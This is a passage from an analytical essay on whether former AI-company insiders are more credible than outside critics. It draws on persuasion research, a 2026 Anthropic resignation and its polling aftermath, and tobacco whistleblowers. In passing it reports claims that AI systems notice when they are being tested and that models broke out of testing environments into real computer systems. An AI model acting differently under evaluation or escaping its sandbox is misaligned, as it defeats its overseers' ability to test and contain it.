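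Lynas also differs from an insider defector because he left a protest movement, not a company, and moved from alarm to reassurance. His counterpart in AI would be a veteran campaigner who announces that the technology is safe after all. Lyons and colleagues say that shifts from reassurance to alarm might work differently. Their viewers also had little at stake. Only 19% thought the issue very or extremely important, and 8% said they knew a lot about it.

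Two older experiments found that converts seem more credible. In Dutton (1973), speakers who had abandoned their organisation's position won more trust and changed more opinions than speakers who kept to it. In Levine and Valle (1975), people who heard a message against alcohol thought better of a reformed alcoholic than of a lifelong teetotaller. The second comparison is close to the one between a defector and an outside critic. But a reformed alcoholic has first-hand experience of the harm, which most AI engineers do not. In that respect he is more like the people a technology has hurt.

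### Criticism from inside the group

The social psychologist Matthew Hornsey has studied why groups accept criticism from their own members more readily than from outsiders. He argues that people assume a fellow member cares about the group and wants to improve it, but suspect an outsider of hostility.

This could give defectors an advantage, but mainly with their former colleagues. Coxon's warning criticised those who build AI, and very few of the people his posts reached build it. To everyone else, he and an academic critic are both outsiders talking about somebody else's industry. Even former colleagues may no longer see a defector as one of them, particularly one who has called their work reckless. A serving insider such as Hubinger has a better claim to be criticising his own side.

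The Lynas experiment is a partial test, because environmentalists watched a fellow environmentalist say their movement had been wrong. Lyons and colleagues found no reliable difference in the conversion videos' effect between people who identified as environmentalists and those who didn't, but the sample of 727 was too small to rule out a modest difference.

### Testing a defector against an outside critic

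None of these experiments had a former employee of an AI company and an outside critic give the same warning. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Every participant could read the same short statement, attributed to one of four speakers: an engineer who has resigned from an AI company, an engineer who still works there, a university researcher who has never worked for one, or a speaker with no description. The last group would provide the baseline that the Yale experiment lacked.

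Half of the participants would read a report of something that happened, such as a company releasing a model after it had failed a safety test. The other half would read a forecast, such as AI causing a catastrophe within ten years. If audiences reason well, the engineers should have a large advantage with the report and a much smaller one with the forecast. If the advantage is equally large for both, people are treating an insider's access as evidence for claims that it does not support.

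The experimenters would need a large sample. The number of people required in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two speakers, is roughly:

$$n \approx \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation takes about 390 people per group, or some 3,100 for all eight combinations of speaker and statement. Testing whether the defector's advantage is a fifth of a standard deviation larger for the report than for the forecast takes about 780 per group, because it means comparing four averages instead of two.

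The experimenters could also tell some readers of the former engineer's statement that she gave up $2 million in shares. Comparing these readers with the others would show whether the sacrifice makes her more credible than resigning alone does. Participants should rate the speaker's knowledge and honesty separately, and the experimenters should ask participants again after four weeks whether they believe the statement.

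Another version could use real past warnings, half of which proved right and half wrong, with company and product names removed. Participants would estimate how likely each warning was to be true. The experimenters could then compare those estimates with what happened, and see whether a label such as "former employee" makes people's judgements more accurate or only more confident.

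## The AI resignations of September 2026 and how the public took them

In September 2026 a researcher's resignation from Anthropic brought his warning to an enormous audience, and within a week pollsters were asking Americans what they thought of AI. Nobody chose at random who would see the warning, so we can't use the episode to measure how much it persuaded people. We can still examine what he claimed, who backed him up, and who thought the whole thing was a stunt.

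### Earlier resignations

Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that when Hinton left Google in May 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and data centres were not yet a political issue. Jan Leike, a lead safety researcher at OpenAI, resigned a year later, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month (Fortune, 2024), so he apparently objected to how OpenAI built advanced AI rather than to anyone building it. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, declaring that "the world is in peril". His reasons were less clear than Leike's. According to Gizmodo, he blamed "a whole series of interconnected crises" in his letter. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government, without resigning,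 to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from a huge amount of text. On the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and that neither was acting responsibly. He said they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human.) Stanciuc reported that Coxon was leaving the industry, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) adds that he called on other staff to rethink their work.

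Most of those three years were at OpenAI. Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months. *I Agree With Jacob*, a post by the blogger paddo (2026), cites a report that Coxon joined in July and critics who say he lasted six weeks. Even four months is a short time to learn how a company makes decisions.

Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any of their shares vest, so Coxon left two months too early to keep any. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. But he still has equity in OpenAI, which will probably lose value if his warning leads governments to restrict AI, but could gain if talk of doom persuades investors that AI is immensely powerful, as some sceptics believe it does. His sacrifice is also harder to assess as a costly signal than Kokotajlo's, because neither he nor Mills said how much he gave up.

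By 13 September the first post had 169 million views and 790,000 likes, according to paddo. Leike's resignation post had reached 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million.

### What he claimed

Coxon's posts and his interview with Mills contain all four types of claim:

| Claim type | What Coxon said | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact seen | Executives "express fear privately" but choose calmer words for the press | Colleagues who heard them |
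| Fact seen | AI systems notice when someone is testing them | Researchers with access to the systems |
| Cause | Pressure to race makes companies cut corners | Investigators who compare safety checks under more and less pressure |
| Motive | Anthropic races because it believes nobody else will act responsibly | Anyone with its leaders' statements and internal messages |
| Forecast | AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power | Nobody yet |

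In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. This describes his colleagues' beliefs and would be true even if all of them were wrong, but it is easy to misread as a forecast of extinction. A reader who learns that other employees have confirmed his statement may think they confirmed the danger itself.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". So when he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he was judging the race itself to be irresponsible, not reporting hidden misconduct at Anthropic. Stanciuc similarly points out that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure on it.

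He cited the year's security incidents as evidence of danger. But OpenAI and Anthropic had announced over the summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems, so an outside critic could also have cited those incidents. The public learned more from Kokotajlo's second-hand story about Bing in India.

In two posts about what should happen next, Coxon wrote that a private company should not be the one to launch the final stage of AI development, and that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". A reporter complained in Fortune (2026) that the thread was one more doomsday post that left the public anxious and unsure what to do. That seems a little unfair, since Coxon had suggested a ban, although he did not explain how it would work.

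### Colleagues who agreed

Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was correct, writing, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and his colleague Samuel Marks also supported it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that this was a time for "extreme caution".

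In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation. *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, by marketing professionals at ContentGrip, advises companies that a critic who leaves is a manageable risk, but that colleagues who publicly agree with the critic can be a bigger problem.

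Hubinger knows what he believes, and he could have lost his job for saying it. His reply and the others make it nearly certain that some senior people at these companies fear extinction. The replies are weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone, because Hubinger's forecast comes from the same company as Coxon's and the two may well have drawn on the same conversations and documents. Even paddo, who was impressed by the replies, describes the 10% as "a belief, not a measurement".

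Hubinger also didn't endorse everything Coxon said, since Hubinger's view that Anthropic is trying its best is hard to square with the claim that it is not acting responsibly. A handful of replies can't show how common the fear is among employees, because those who thought Coxon was talking nonsense had good reasons not to reply.

A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo compared the essay with the thread and found that Amodei and Coxon agreed on the danger but not on the remedy. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

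A chief executive who agrees that his product might kill everyone seems to be speaking against his own interests. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Williamson* suggests judging each part of such a statement separately. Amodei's admission of danger could hurt Anthropic, so it is some evidence that he is sincere about it. The proposed remedy would let Anthropic keep training models, so his candour about the danger is no reason to trust him on the remedy.

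### Was it an organised campaign?

The researcher Parker Thayer called the thread "the start of a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) sets out his evidence. Accounts belonging to people who warn of AI-induced extinction shared Coxon's thread in its first minutes, when how far a post spreads on X depends heavily on who shares it. Thayer placed these people in the same overlapping funding networks as the AI companies. One of the funders, Coefficient Giving, gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Another, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gets some of its money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Both men have invested in Anthropic. Thayer also thought it suspiciously convenient that Coxon came forward just as radical AI legislation was about to appear.

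Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, replied that the groundwork for this "psy op" went back a long time and that the thread was "just the match that lit the fire". Within days he endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). That makes him an unusual sceptic, though someone can want a slowdown and still think a campaign manufactured the panic.

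Other evidence of planning emerged. paddo reports that the Wall Street Journal's exclusive on the resignation, which quoted Coxon, came out 18 minutes before the thread. Three accounts that post about AI policy then shared the thread within 15 minutes. The forum post *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026) reposted a summary by the news outlet Pirate Wires, which reported on 24 September that a public relations firm called DEY. was booking Coxon's interviews. The firm represents many prominent people in AI safety. One source told the outlet that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for one of them, Nate Soares, to overlap with Coxon's announcement. Coxon had earlier insisted that he was not working with any third-party organisation, and the thread included the sentence "This is not a marketing stunt."

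Coxon almost certainly planned his announcement with at least one newspaper, because an exclusive appeared 18 minutes before it. The planning is weak evidence about his sincerity, since someone who sincerely thought humanity was in danger would be about as likely as a fraud to want a big audience.

The report about DEY. is more serious because it contradicts him. It rests on anonymous sources, but the firm's other clients and the broadcasters who booked Coxon would know whether it is true. If it is, he misled people about who was helping him, and listeners should trust him less on things only he can vouch for, such as what executives told him in private. They would still have no reason to change their minds about what Hubinger believes or whether AI systems notice tests.

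The funding ties Thayer cites are the weakest part of the case. They connect donors to Anthropic and to some of the people who spread the thread, but they do not show that any donor paid Coxon or told him what to write. Donors mostly fund people they already agree with, so those people would probably have shared a thread like Coxon's without being asked. Accusing Anthropic of gambling with everyone's lives while it prepared to sell shares to the public would also be an odd way to enrich its investors.

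Some critics make a milder charge that doesn't assume a conspiracy. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction can also advertise the technology as extraordinarily powerful. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* was mocking from the headline on, but it reported that Coxon did not stand to profit from Anthropic's shares.

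### What Americans told pollsters

Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, less than a week after the thread and immediately after Amodei's essay. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% rated the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity as "almost certain", 20% as "significant" and 26% as moderate. These add up to 63%, which appeared in headlines as "about two-thirds". Another 22% saw a very small risk or none. Without the moderate answers, the total would be 37%.

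In the same poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% called the warnings marketing. This is fairly good news for insiders' credibility, but the question was about leaders of AI companies, so the answers do not show how people see an employee who quits or a professor who never worked at one.

Nor do people trust those leaders in general. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% had little or no trust in them. If both polls are about right, then at least 24% of Americans distrust AI leaders but think they mean what they say about extinction:

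$$50\% + 74\% - 100\% = 24\%$$

We would expect this if people reason as they did about the criminal who argued for stronger prosecutors. Alternatively, they may think the leaders are sincere but incompetent.

The Quinnipiac University Poll found more alarm than Politico had, with 38% of adults very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But the two polls asked different questions, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could tell Politico that the risk is very small and tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned, without contradicting themselves. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

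CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that the public would rather slow development than stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a September survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents called the pace "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

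### Why the polls can't measure Coxon's effect

Americans were already worried. Gallup (2026) found that they had cooled towards AI during the year, after two years of improving attitudes. YouGov (2026) had asked about the pace of AI in May, and the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, had asked about a pause the previous autumn. Comparing their results with the September polls gives a surprising picture:

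| Subject | Earlier poll | September 2026 poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | 71% (YouGov, May 2026) | 64% (Ortutay and Sanders) |
| Pause development | Just under two-thirds (Future of Life Institute, October 2025) | 48% (The Express Tribune) |

The poll results probably differ because the pollsters asked different questions, not because the most widely seen warning about AI in years made people calmer. The Future of Life Institute asked whether people supported an immediate pause until developers had proved AI safe. Politico made respondents choose between pausing, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing for the sake of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options; 30% of respondents chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down.

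In September, Quinnipiac University Poll repeated one question from its March survey. It found that 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which it describes as little changed. This is the best before-and-after comparison available, and it suggests that neither Coxon nor anything else that summer shifted people's general view of AI by much. But people could easily have become more afraid of extinction without changing their view of how AI would affect their daily lives.

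Even a rise in that fear would be hard to credit to Coxon. Between March and September OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins, more than 1,100 employees signed the open letter, and opposition to data centres spread. Then Amodei's essay came out the day before Politico's pollsters started work. To isolate the thread, a pollster would have had to ask the same question just before 8 September and again by 11 September. With samples the size of Politico's, the margin of error on the difference between the two would be:

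$$\sqrt{2.2^2 + 2.2^2} \approx 3.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

A thread that changed the minds of five million American adults, about 2% of them, could therefore have left no visible trace.

A study from the month before suggests that warnings alone don't persuade people very well. Engagious (2026) tested messages about AI policy, and in its first round cited other people's warnings to try to make respondents worry about catastrophic risks. These messages failed to make a plausible case. Respondents supported all six proposed policies whether or not they were worried about catastrophe.

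### Attention for insiders and for outsiders

Outside critics had been making a more detailed version of Coxon's argument for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has never sold an AI system. In 2025 the institute published *The Problem*, a free introduction to the danger of extinction. That same year Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title makes a stronger claim than anything in Coxon's thread.

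A book that costs money and takes days to read can't be compared with a free post by counting views. But the reception of Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests why readers care who is speaking. Ethics Unwrapped, a project at the University of Texas, discussed the book and found only one set of claims it felt qualified to assess, in a chapter on why people play down catastrophic risks. Readers who can't judge the technical argument have to go by something else, and it is easy to understand that someone worked at the company. Senator Bernie Sanders relied on Coxon's insider status when he responded to Coxon, writing that "the very people building this technology" admit that it could threaten humanity's future, a description that doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares.

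Insider status alone does not explain the size of Coxon's audience. Sharma had left the same company seven months earlier after working on safeguards, which Coxon had not, but his post got about 1 million views to Coxon's 169 million. Leike was more senior than either of them, yet Coxon's audience was 28 times the size of his.

paddo credits the colleagues who confirmed the story. The timing fits, since Hubinger had replied before most Americans woke up on 9 September, but a post has to be doing well already before people like Hubinger feel they must answer it.

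Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed. In polls, opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing. This shift explains Leike's smaller audience better than it explains Sharma's, because Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* also casts doubt on whether fear of AI and anger about data centres are the same feeling.

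The other possibility is luck. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. A cascade can start with something as trivial as which account shares a post first. It can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so the 169 million views are no reason to believe Coxon over Sharma, or over Yudkowsky and Soares.

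If Pirate Wires' source is right about the bookings, a publicist used an insider's resignation to get Soares, an outside critic, on the air, and Soares may have been among those who benefited most. That would be the opposite of what Farrell worries about, which is that repentant insiders take up airtime that belongs to outside critics.

### What followed

Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though paddo notes he was already drafting it. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. President Trump dismissed the warnings and opposed a slowdown, which he argued would help China. Ortutay and Sanders reported that by October 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party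 had an advantage on the issue.

When Coxon resigned, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Fortune reported. A high price for those shares would fit the view that talk of extinction is a sales pitch, but it would fit equally well with investors having read Coxon's or Hubinger's posts and decided to buy despite the risk of extinction.

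## Tobacco: what company insiders added to outside science

We may not know for years whether Jacob Coxon was right about AI. Warnings about cigarettes are easier to judge because scientists have measured the harm and courts have examined the companies' files. Outside scientists linked smoking to lung cancer more than 40 years before any prominent tobacco insider spoke out. The insiders who came forward in the 1990s mainly added evidence of what the companies had known and hidden.

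### How outsiders found the harm

Lung cancer became six times as common among men over 45 between 1930 and 1945, according to *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the British medical profession's 1962 report on smoking. Better diagnosis might explain some of the rise. At Britain's publicly funded Medical Research Council, Richard Doll, a doctor who had been studying stomach ulcers, and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill looked for the cause. They suspected tarmac or car fumes, according to *Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors*.

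Their 1950 study was a *case-control study*, which compares people who have a disease with similar people who don't. Interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals and 709 patients of the same sex and similar age who had other illnesses. Each group included 649 men. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. The *odds ratio* divides the odds that a man with the disease smoked by the odds that a man without it did:

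$$\frac{647/2}{622/27} \approx 14$$

This figure is rough because it depends heavily on two men, but chance would almost never produce so wide a gap. The comparison group was essential because 80% of British men smoked in 1950, according to *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005). A doctor who noticed that nearly all his lung cancer patients smoked could have found almost as many smokers among his patients with broken legs.

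Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published a similar American study that year. Of 605 men with lung cancer, 96.5% had smoked at least moderately heavily for many years, compared with 73.7% of male hospital patients without cancer.

Case-control studies rely on patients' memories of how much they smoked. Cohort studies avoid this by asking people about their smoking first and then tracking who falls ill. Doll and Hill ran one with more than 30,000 British doctors. By 1964, a committee advising the US Surgeon General could draw on seven cohort studies, in which smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives that figure, along with a combined odds ratio of 5.43 from 25 case-control studies. The committee concluded that smoking "is causally related to lung cancer in men" (quoted in *Blowing Smoke*).

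The American Tobacco Company had studied tobacco workers, who smoked heavily as a group, and found no extra deaths. The committee dismissed these studies because they did not record which workers smoked and compared the workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work. Although the company had easy access to thousands of smokers, its evidence was worse than what outside researchers gathered with questionnaires.

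### What Americans believed before insiders spoke

Duch, Tedin and Williams (2018), in *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking*, collected decades of polls on whether smoking is one of the causes of lung cancer. These are some of Gallup's results for American adults:

| Date | Said that smoking is a cause of lung cancer |
|---|---|
| January 1954 | 39% |
| June–July 1957 | 50% |
| July 1963 | 53% |
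| March 1964 | 62% |
| August 1977 | 81% |
| July 1990 | 94% |
| September 1999 | 92% |

The outside scientists got attention easily. In June 1954, 90% of Americans had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 39% believed it. Belief rose by nine percentage points between July 1963 and March 1964, a period that included the Surgeon General's report, and it kept rising for decades.

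By 1990 almost everyone accepted the link between smoking and cancer, so the defectors of the 1990s can't have done much to persuade people of it. Belief had taken 23 years to rise from 39% to 81%, and an earlier defector with a company's private research might have shortened that time. These polls asked only about cancer, and the insiders had more to add on whether nicotine is addictive.

### Victor DeNoble's rats

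In 1980 Philip Morris hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble to help find a substitute for nicotine that would affect the brain the same way but spare the heart. He first needed a way to measure how rewarding rats found nicotine itself. As DeNoble explained in *Written Direct Testimony* for a later federal lawsuit, his team connected a rat's vein to a pump and gave the rat two levers, only one of which delivered nicotine. The rats pressed the nicotine lever more and more, and kept pressing it.

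Outside researchers had already published at least three studies of rats giving themselves nicotine, but they had used food to encourage the rats, which made it hard to tell what the rats were working for. DeNoble's team avoided using food by delivering each dose in 3–4 seconds instead of 11–13. Rats then given a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain did not take nicotine, but rats given a drug that blocks its effects only in the rest of the body kept taking it, which showed that the reward came from nicotine's effects on the brain.

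DeNoble did not exaggerate these results. He called nicotine a "weak reinforcer", meaning that rats would not work as hard for it as for cocaine. Rats that had been receiving nicotine regularly did not change their behaviour when his team took it away, so he had no evidence of withdrawal. He also explained in memos to managers that a drug can pass the lever test without being addictive.

The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted his paper on the lever experiments, but in July 1983 his managers told him to withdraw it. The only study they encouraged him to publish found no withdrawal symptoms. Outsiders who read only what the company wanted to publish would have been misled, even if every sentence was true.

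In April 1984 Philip Morris closed the laboratory and had the rats killed. DeNoble testified that the company told him the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. Two years later he presented related research at a conference, and a company lawyer wrote to him that he had broken his confidentiality agreement, which had no end date. The rat study became public only in the spring of 1994, when Congressman Henry Waxman released it. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Philip Morris denied suppressing the results and denied having found that nicotine was addictive.

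DeNoble testified mostly about things he had seen or heard himself. He recalled an executive, Ross Millhiser, asking why he should risk "a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever to get nicotine". When another executive visited the laboratory and asked whether the rats' behaviour meant that nicotine was addictive, a company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer.

DeNoble said that managers valued the withdrawal study because they wanted evidence against addiction. He was inferring their motive, but he had some support, because his boss had called the study's finding "most important for PM and the industry" in a memo recommending him for promotion. When asked whether Philip Morris had ever used his research to change its cigarettes, DeNoble said he did not know.

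### The documents Merrell Williams copied

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, that worked for Brown & Williamson, took thousands of pages of the company's confidential papers. An unknown sender using the name "Mr. Butts" sent them to Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, according to Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*. In July 1995 Glantz and his colleagues analysed them in a series of medical journal articles, including *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995).

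In a July 1963 memo, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote that nicotine is addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. In 1994 the company's chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, told Congress that he believed nicotine was not addictive.

Readers could learn from the documents Williams copied without trusting him, because once a document is known to be genuine, the honesty of the person who copied it hardly matters. The same is true of the files that Frances Haugen later took from Facebook. But someone who copies only the most damaging pages can still mislead readers about the rest. Williams also did not need to understand the science, since Glantz's team could interpret the papers.

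### What Jeffrey Wigand knew

Jeffrey Wigand was Brown & Williamson's head of research from January 1989 until March 1993, when Sandefur had him fired. He admitted that he had kept quiet for a time because the company paid him $300,000 a year. After firing him, the company sued him and cut off health benefits that one of his daughters needed. It restored them when he signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement.

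Wigand's costly signal was breaking that agreement. He was earning $30,000 a year as a schoolteacher when the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast his interview in February 1996. The transcript, which Lautenberg (1996) included in *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed*, a Senate speech, contains claims of very different kinds:

| Wigand's claim | How he knew | What others found or said |
|---|---|---|
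| The company used ammonia to speed up the absorption of nicotine | His work as head of research | Internal reports described the use of ammonia to boost nicotine delivery |
| A company lawyer cut talk of safer cigarettes from the minutes of a scientific meeting | He attended the meeting and saw the new version | The lawyer denied it in testimony |
| Sandefur kept coumarin, a flavouring that causes tumours in mice, in pipe tobacco to protect sales | He said he was told so after complaining to Sandefur | Documents showed its use until at least 1992, but the company denied any risk to smokers |
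| Sandefur lied to Congress about what he believed | He inferred it from how people talked inside the company | Company lawyers denied it |

The ammonia claim has the best support. *Tobacco Firm Shows How Ammonia Spurs Delivery of Nicotine* (Freedman, 1995) described two Brown & Williamson reports stating that leading American companies added ammonia compounds to their cigarettes. Wigand had secretly told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the practice the year before. His claim about Sandefur is the hardest to prove, because a chief executive who had read that nicotine is addictive may still have convinced himself that it isn't.

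Although Wigand was head of research, there was also a good deal he did not know. He told the journalist Marie Brenner that when he asked about two names, Ariel and Hippo, at company dinners, people would "clam up". *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner 1996) reports that he learned only from documents taken by Williams, a paralegal, that these were health-related studies the parent company had conducted in Switzerland. When Wigand said that executives had known the dangers all along, he was partly relying on the same papers as Glantz, so the two men were not fully independent witnesses.

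### The dossier

Brown & Williamson paid investigators to look into Wigand's past. They produced a 500-page dossier called *The Misconduct of Jeffrey S. Wigand Available in the Public Record*, with headings such as "Lies on Wigand's Résumés" and "Mental Illness". One entry recorded that he once returned an allegedly damaged knife to its manufacturer. The company also hired John Scanlon, a public relations man, who told journalists that Wigand was a habitual liar.

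Someone on the company's legal team suggested sending the dossier to The Wall Street Journal. Brenner writes that nobody at the company had checked it for accuracy. The Journal's reporters checked it and concluded that many of the serious allegations were "backed by scanty or contradictory evidence" and that some were "demonstrably untrue", including the claim that Wigand had pleaded guilty to shoplifting. A lawyer for the company insisted that the dossier contained no material inaccuracies.

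It is fair to investigate whether a witness has a record of lying, but much of this dossier was almost no evidence of dishonesty, because honest people are about as likely to do things such as return a damaged knife. The most relevant charge was that Wigand had contradicted himself in testimony about fire-safe cigarettes. He explained that a severance agreement had restricted what he could say the first time, and that he had since analysed papers from Philip Morris. The contradiction was a good reason to check his other claims. They still needed checking after the Journal's investigation, which cleared him of several accusations but did not show that he was right about Brown & Williamson.

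A former colleague of Wigand's told Time, for *Tobacco Blues*, that he thought the company wanted to send a signal to anyone else considering testifying. If so, it was raising the risk of speaking out, which would make later warnings more convincing but also much rarer.

### The settlement and the trial

In 1994 Mississippi became the first state to sue the tobacco industry for the cost of treating smokers. Its attorney general, Mike Moore, predicted that Wigand's testimony would be "devastating", though Moore had an interest in promoting his own witness. In the 1998 settlement, the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion, according to Blizzard's *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*. The settlement doesn't show which evidence worried the companies most, or how much they would have paid if Wigand had stayed silent.

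It also required the companies to put their internal documents online, according to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china*, a study of Japan Tobacco. The public archive now holds more than 14 million documents, which largely removes the worry that Williams had picked an unrepresentative few.

The federal government brought its own case, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than 50 years. She also found that they had suppressed research, destroyed documents and manipulated nicotine to keep people addicted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts* (Rotman, Ballweg and Gray, 2022) reports that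 her 1,682-page ruling identified 145 acts of racketeering. The government had alleged that the company's warning letter to DeNoble was one such act.

To prove that cigarettes cause cancer, researchers had to compare smokers with non-smokers, which outsiders could do if they had enough patients. The government could prove concealment only by showing that the companies knew one thing and told the public another. Doll and Hill's figures could show that a denial was false, but not that the person making it knew better. For that, the government needed company files or people who had worked at the companies.

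The files seem to have mattered more. Rotman and colleagues say that internal documents from the states' lawsuits informed the ruling, and even DeNoble's testimony relied on documents. He remembered a colleague predicting cigarette sales with more than 80% accuracy from the amounts of nicotine and acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke, while notes from a 1982 meeting recorded 96%. He also remembered testing a nicotine substitute on rats but could not find the results. A 1981 progress report confirmed that the experiment had been under way.

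Witnesses still helped by explaining the files and leading people to them. The notes from 1982 referred only to "A + N", and DeNoble could tell the court what the letters stood for. Two weeks after Waxman released DeNoble's study, tobacco executives reluctantly agreed to give his subcommittee all their animal research, the Los Angeles Times reported.

According to the Los Angeles Times, Kessler held that the government had not shown that the companies deliberately kept safer cigarettes off the market. That allegation is close to one of Wigand's best-known charges, that Sandefur told him to stop talking about a safer cigarette because it would expose the company to lawsuits over all its other products. Sandefur's lawyers called Wigand's account false. Even if it was accurate, one executive's remark would not show why a whole industry sold the cigarettes it did.

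### When the harm has not happened yet

Doll and Hill needed people who were already ill, so nobody can conduct such a study of a catastrophe that has not happened, like the one Coxon warned about. Outsiders had established that tobacco was dangerous before insiders revealed who knew it, but insiders and outsiders have to argue about whether a future danger exists at all.

This makes some insiders more valuable than they were with tobacco. The first signs that a new technology is dangerous may appear in its maker's own tests, and an employee who reveals a failed test may provide the only evidence the public has. But somebody still has to work out what the test implies outside the laboratory. DeNoble pointed out that a drug's effect on rats does not always predict its effect on people, since alcohol is a weak reinforcer in rats too. Researchers could check his findings about nicotine against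 millions of smokers, but they may have no similar way to check an AI system's test results until people have used the system widely or it has done the damage.

Waiting for the kind of proof the Surgeon General's committee had would mean waiting for many people to die. If a disaster could happen all at once, governments may have to act on much weaker evidence. That is a reason to consider serious warnings carefully, whether they come from an engineer who has resigned or a professor who never worked for the company.

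Proof of concealment would also be weaker evidence of the danger itself. Yeaman's memo alone shows only what he believed, and it was so damaging because other evidence showed that nicotine is addictive. Suppose a leaked memo showed that the head of an AI company had privately predicted a catastrophe while telling the public there was nothing to fear. The memo would prove that he had deceived people, but his prediction could still be wrong. At Anthropic, Hubinger and Amodei have already stated their fears in public, so a leaked memo repeating them would add very little.

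## Social media: what former employees revealed and what they only believed

Social media is a harder case than tobacco because researchers have studied its effects on teenagers for years and still disagree about how much harm it does. Some former employees said they regretted what they had helped build, while others provided records or described what they had seen at work.

### Regret without records

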